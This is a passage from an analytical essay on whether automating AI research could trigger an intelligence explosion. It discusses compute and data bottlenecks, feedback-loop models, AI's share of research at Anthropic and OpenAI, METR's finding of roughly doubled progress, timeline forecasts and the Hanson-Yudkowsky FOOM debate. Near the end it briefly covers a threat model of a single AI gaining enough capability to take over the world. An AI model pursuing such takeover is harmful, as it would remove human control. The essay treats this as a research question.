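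A METR experiment also gives some direct evidence on how quickly AI agents doing research run out of ideas. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The curve showing the agents' progress comes from a single run on one task, and better agents might find improvements that these ones missed. Still, a developer may not always be able to buy more progress by running agents for longer.

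### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. Automation could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold without adding any chips for their experiments, so a shortage of compute could still limit how fast research moves.

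How much this matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. A power company can burn more gas when coal is scarce, so gas and coal are substitutes. A bicycle maker with plenty of wheels and no frames can't make any bicycles, so wheels and frames are complements. Economists describe the cases in between with this formula, in which L is research labour, K is compute for experiments and F is the amount of effective research they produce together:

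F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for bicycle parts, and above 1 for inputs that replace each other fairly easily. The halves give labour and compute equal weight, which is only an illustration. With compute fixed, the formula gives the following results:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effective research with 1,000 times the labour | Effective research with unlimited labour |
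|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection before arguing against it. In its worked example, ρ is −0.2 (σ = 0.83), and unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That would be more than enough for an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, though progress could not accelerate forever. With a σ of 0.5, the same labour would only double the pace.

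When σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but a software-driven explosion is still harder to achieve. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, doubling the labour alone increases effective research by only 26%. An explosion would then require a third of r to exceed 1, so r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill note that this adjustment puts all their central estimates below 1, with 1.89 becoming 0.63 and 1.26 becoming 0.42.

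Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. A company that can easily replace one with the other should buy more of whichever has become cheaper. When they counted all research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When they counted experiments at close to the scale of the largest models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. These two results correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table, so the same study supports both the view that compute hardly matters and the view that it strictly limits progress.

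The two results differ because near-frontier experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. Suppose a company's research compute grows tenfold while its largest training run grows fivefold. By the first measure, its supply of experiments has grown tenfold, but by the second it has only doubled. Chan and colleagues conclude from the available data that a software-driven explosion is not possible if researchers need ever larger experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion.

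Nobody knows whether researchers need to run large experiments. Small ones may reveal little about what works in a model thousands of times larger. But developers already use scaling laws, curves fitted to the results of small training runs, to predict how well large ones will perform. Millions of AIs doing research might improve these predictions, find ways to run experiments with less computing power, or turn to ideas that need fewer experiments.

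History gives another reason to doubt that compute is a hard limit. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements (a low σ), a shortage of either should have nearly halted progress, and that hasn't happened. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has grown much more slowly than total compute. Forethought concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow an explosion until its late stages.

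An experiment could provide better evidence than any of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that only work at scale

Compute could also hold back progress after the research is done, because some algorithms need a large training run to be useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale multiplied efficiency by about 2,700,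 and the rest multiplied it by about 2.6.

For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. A developer who had discovered it but had only 2012 levels of compute would have had little use for it.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to illustrate how limited compute could stop the loop. In it, capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to a million adds nothing until the developer gets more compute, so an automated laboratory in this position could keep inventing better algorithms without producing a better AI.

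They also suggest that the problem may be less serious, because developers expected compute to keep growing and looked for algorithms that would exploit that growth. Developers had little incentive to find the best use of a fixed stock of chips, although academic laboratories with small budgets do this to some extent. AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might find many algorithms that nobody has looked for. Gundlach's results cover only algorithms that people chose to develop, so they can't show how many undiscovered algorithms would make better use of fixed compute.

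The supply of chips may grow, but scarce power, scarce capital and public opposition limit how fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Tasks that resist automation

Research tasks that people still do at their old pace limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole, as Amdahl's law describes. The Baumol effect is a similar pattern in economics, in which activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of total costs.

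The limit moves as AI systems learn to do more of the tasks, so whether it prevents an explosion depends on how fast they learn. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek examined this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

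Their general method covers several technologies that improve one another. For each pair, it measures how much faster one technology would improve if the other were 1% better. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and that 1% better hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.3%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because its effect on its own progress is below 1. Together they do accelerate, because the product of their effects on each other (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is larger than the product of the amounts by which they fall short of 1 (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). (Equivalently, the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects is above 1.) So an obstacle that would stop a loop confined to software might not stop a broader one, although the broader one would have to wait for new chips and factories.

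*Efficiency vs Capability* applies a similar idea to software alone. Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, α. Efficiency is the amount of work that AI systems get out of each unit of compute on the tasks they can do. In his model, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only to

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

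where L is the output of the human researchers alone, and σ now measures how easily one research task can make up for another. If σ is 0, every task is indispensable and automating 90% of them allows at most a tenfold increase, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. This value comes from general models of AI and economic growth, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research.

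An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks. The model never reaches full automation, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough.

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimated capability progress from METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined it with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests and found that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. He credited 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute.

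On these figures, the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and the threshold for both is 1. Tadepalli then varied all his estimates at random within plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence.

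The result makes human-only tasks look like a smaller obstacle than diminishing returns, but it depends on METR's tests being a fair sample of AI research. The tests have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Tadepalli's figure for how fast the remaining work disappears is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If longer time horizons don't make AI systems better at choosing research directions, the systems could complete week-long programming tasks and still need people to tell them what to work on. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. But it also omits any extra benefit from AI systems becoming better than any human at choosing directions, which could make an explosion more likely.

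The figure for how fast AI becomes more efficient is no more certain, because the four estimates that Tadepalli averaged differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest, about 9% a year, is the part of Gundlach's result that does not depend on scale. No intelligence explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

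Automation may also proceed unevenly within software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, of which AI can improve only one. If the steps use equal resources, reducing one step's use to zero only halves the total. AI might greatly accelerate the easy improvements and produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the other step accounts for most of the resources used. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as in making code faster, and least where checking requires a large training run, such as in designing new model architectures.

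### Running out of data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text for training will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Expert demonstrations are another source of training data, but experts may struggle to demonstrate skills that no human has.

The main workaround for a shortage of data is to train models on their own successful attempts, as developers already do in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research is also easy to check, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training became faster. A biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment, and the result may still be ambiguous. A shortage of data might therefore have little effect on how quickly AI systems improve at AI research, while greatly slowing their progress in medicine.

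The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while most of the economy is barely affected. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. It might not stay narrow, since AI researchers could discover how to make a model learn well from very few examples, which would help in every field.

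Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text. If so, estimates of r partly measure improvements in data that an AI researcher can't produce by reasoning alone. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. Developers can probably make the gains from filtering only once. Practice problems and simulated working environments seem more promising, because AI systems can help build them.

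### Waiting for training runs

Each large training run takes months, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. They say a developer could avoid the wait by improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again. Developers could also give agents better tools and instructions, which requires no training. Nobody knows how far a developer could get with these methods before needing a new model.

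Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that developers could also shorten the training runs. When an algorithm halves the compute needed for training, developers normally use the saving to train a more capable model in the same time. They could instead train an equally capable model in half the time. In the essay's example, software efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of software research to double. Halving the training time as well would take one more doubling, so the whole cycle would run twice as fast after six doublings instead of five.

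If that example is realistic, training time delays the acceleration without stopping it. But a doubling in software efficiency that the developer uses to shorten the training run does not also make the model more capable. Each further halving of the training time requires another doubling, and developers will have fewer available for this if software improvements start to run out. Testing a new model also takes time that a faster training algorithm does not save.

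### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Each of these obstacles weakens a link between better algorithms and faster research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the links in a single test. They draw AI development as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first affects the second. Each arrow's strength, called its elasticity, is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%.

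The test follows every path from the present quality of algorithms to the speed at which algorithms improve. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Progress accelerates without more human labour or compute if the strengths of all the paths add up to more than 1. In the simplest version there are two paths:

(algorithms → speed of improvement) + (algorithms → capabilities) × (capabilities → speed of improvement) > 1

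Suppose 1% better algorithms directly make improvement 0.3% faster. They also raise capabilities by 2%, and each 1% rise in capabilities makes improvement 0.4% faster. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of experimental compute reduces the last effect from 0.4% to 0.3%, the total falls below 1, to 0.9, and progress slows. The growth equation is a special case, in which the direct path has strength 1 − β and the path through the AI workforce has strength λ.

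To apply the test to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the response of research effort to capabilities, which is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
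- the response of capabilities to algorithms, measured in points on the index.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate the response to algorithms, they assume that better algorithms help as much as the same proportional increase in training compute. Across existing models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The remaining number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point.

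Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came after February 2025, it works out at about 9% per point, compounded. Gains of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

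The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even a correct figure for people's own tasks would overstate the gain to research, which also depends on compute. But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest point, because Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to add more than the last. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

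The 15% is at least as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The next table shows the threshold for several of these estimates, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
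| 2.5-fold | Initial training at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training, used in the calibration | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests total research effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year. If it were growing ninefold while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would double to about 31%.

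The calibration also holds the supply of compute fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a fuller version of the test. On their central figures, the loop through algorithms contributes about 0.56 towards the required total of 1, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44. They do not yet have the five further estimates needed to check whether the economic loops do so. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their own firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

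## How much AI research AI already does

AI systems now do much of the day-to-day work at the companies that build them. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The figures measure how much code a company produces, how fast its research goes, and how fast its models become more capable. A company can write far more code without speeding up its research. It can also do research faster without its models improving faster, if ideas get harder to find just as quickly. An intelligence explosion requires models to improve faster.

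### More code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure is probably too low, because it counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the rest.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to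 do this, but without Claude the company would probably have tolerated the errors.

Research also involves much besides coding. Suppose that code and all other work contribute equally to research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that each line is as useful as before. Eight times as much code would then produce about 2.8 (√8) times as much research.

People also have to check what the agents produce, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Individual employees produced more after adopting new AI tools than they had before. That is better evidence than comparing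 keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways, but it still concerns output such as code, sales and contracts.

### Faster research

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

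Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to disclose how it worded its survey question and how long people spent answering. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and how it framed the questions. Both surveys also measure individual output, which can rise faster than the pace of research.

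Tests of particular research skills avoid the problem of self-assessment. Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs do not speed up nearly as much. AlphaEvolve's improvement to one routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test results do show that models have become much better at experimenting towards a goal that someone else has set.

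Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

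Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favours the models. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were a mistake of this kind, a model that won 64% of those cases and 20% of the others would win about 24% overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

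### An automated safety project

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents ran a whole research project. The agents studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

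Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap on an alignment task in about a week. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in five days. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings. They worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people normally work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22 an hour.

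People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do research quickly when they have a reliable score. It is much less informative about research where the main difficulty is deciding what to measure.

### How much people still do

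In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular figures on its use of AI, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that grades research work by how much of it AI does. At the "AI leads" level, AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* (roughly, "Claude already 'leads' 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, 30,000 agents work at once, and RSI has not yet arrived"). More than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. These percentages describe who does the work, so a task can move up a level without finishing any sooner.

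OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the first half of 2026, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

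OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. Experiments per researcher are a better indicator of research speed than lines of code, but OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal over the period, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent running time for each day of human labour, but it did not measure research output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakes the running time for research output.

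By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, roughly four times as much as in early July. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more per token, part of the rise came from higher prices rather than more work.

People therefore still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. Anthropic argues that this might not slow progress much, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. But Anthropic accepts that Amdahl's law applies. If people spend nearly all their time choosing directions, research can go only as fast as they can choose them, unless models learn to choose directions too.

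### Faster progress in capabilities

The most direct evidence on capabilities comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the project.

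METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace, compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
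| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

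Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people, so faster progress alone does not show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

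Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report corrected a misleading impression left by the public version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it.

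The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, which it sets at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

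### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026) explains this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute. If each used to contribute half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range from two to three.
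2. Better algorithms depend on labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute doesn't grow faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it. Cotra's rough guess is that they are now about 10 times as productive as they would be without AI.

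Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but self-reports have the same weaknesses as the March survey, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the second step. For example, a threefold gain in algorithms would need only about 5 times the labour if labour mattered twice as much as experimental compute, but 27 times if it mattered half as much.

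### Researchers' views before the latest evidence

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

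The sample does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers on self-improvement and related workshops, and asked participants to suggest others. People who think the subject has no substance would be less likely to appear in such a search or accept an invitation. Company researchers can see unreleased models, which may explain some of their greater confidence, but their careers and often some of their money also depend on the technology's success.

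Many participants expected AI to become a better programming tool first, then to handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally to run complete research cycles. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 figures mostly describe the middle stage. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck in the last stage and that companies would try to remove them. Human attention is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, although none of the work is fully autonomous yet.

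Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to keep a growing share of systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Some cited the shortage of compute, since a chip serving customers cannot do research at the same time. If they are right, tests of public models will increasingly understate what companies can do, and outsiders will depend on inspections like METR's.

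### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI helps improve AI but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest and that large gains on paper bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to improve very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and he wants better data.

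Naam published this in September, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate, published in November, allows a rough check of his figure. Suppose that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI researchers productive enough to add a further s%, which leads to another s²%, and so on. If s is below 1, these improvements total 1/(1 − s)%, and algorithms eventually improve 1/(1 − s) times as fast as they would from growth in staff and compute alone.

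| Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

Naam's estimate corresponds to the first two rows. The fourth row uses the central figure implied by Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, in which the gain per index point was below their threshold of about 15%. If AI has caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thought. But a loop with only half the strength needed to sustain itself could eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress before the pace levelled off. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Naam's conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, even if it is evidence against his estimate.

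A loop that will level off can look much like one that will run away during the first year. Later measurements should distinguish them, because the pace would settle in the first case and keep rising in the second without faster growth in staff or compute. The calculation also treats s as fixed, although it could rise as AI takes over more of the work or fall as ideas run out.

### Shorter forecasts

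The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, reached a very different conclusion from the same evidence. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's forecasts had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened them sharply, mainly because of METR's report.

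The forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best human team in the world. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

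Their starting point is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in its main estimate is about 0.7. They then projected the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
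| Extend staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would shift more than one row. The earliest date comes from the method most sensitive to such an error. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November, so keeping only the runs that match it selects those in which AI improves unusually fast. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3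 times, these are the wrong runs and the projected date is too early. The forecasters got a later date when they also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 times in May.

Their forecasting record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that test scores and similar measures had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By their November estimate, however, AI's acceleration of its own development was five months ahead of the scenario.

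The projections also assume that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to the judgement a superhuman researcher needs. METR's main measure covers well-specified tasks. There is much less public evidence about judgement, and in Anthropic's test the models rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions.

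## Whether an explosion needs a single agent

Good's argument begins with one machine, but the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic comes from thousands of agents that each do part of the research, while people still choose most of the problems. Someone can therefore accept that AI can speed up AI research and still doubt that one superintelligent agent must start the process. Doubting that a single mind would do the work is also different from doubting that a single project would pull far ahead of everyone else. For example, a company that secretly ran a million cooperating agents might pull far ahead without relying on a single mind.

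### The 2008 debate

In a series of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether a lone project could pull far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. He meant that within weeks or hours, one AI would become far more capable than anything else around, and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

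Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought the gains would be spread widely. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

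The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and which no single theory could make vastly better.

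Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because a better mouse doesn't change the engineer's brain. If an AI invents a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can install the method in itself and use it while working on the next improvement.

He also thought that such improvements would not spread. Two AIs that saw the same apple would form concepts in effectively different languages, and AIs with different designs would have even more trouble exchanging ideas or code. Hanson replied that new technologies start in many styles, as when some early cars ran on steam, and then converge on a standard. Sharing then becomes easier, he argued, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that build on each other's work.

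At the end of the debate, Hanson estimated that an AI's capability would have to rise by more than twenty orders of magnitude for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Doing that in a week would mean doubling every two to three hours. Yudkowsky replied that much of the growth would come in the years before the critical point, or after the AI had acquired advanced nanotechnology. He added that a FOOM lasting two years would still support his argument. That is a large concession, and it brings his claim closer to current models of AI progress. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster in about seventeen months, which would qualify as fast by that standard.

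### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, scores the predictions that can now be checked and finds that Hanson probably did a little better. The table lists the review's main items and adds the question of specialisation.

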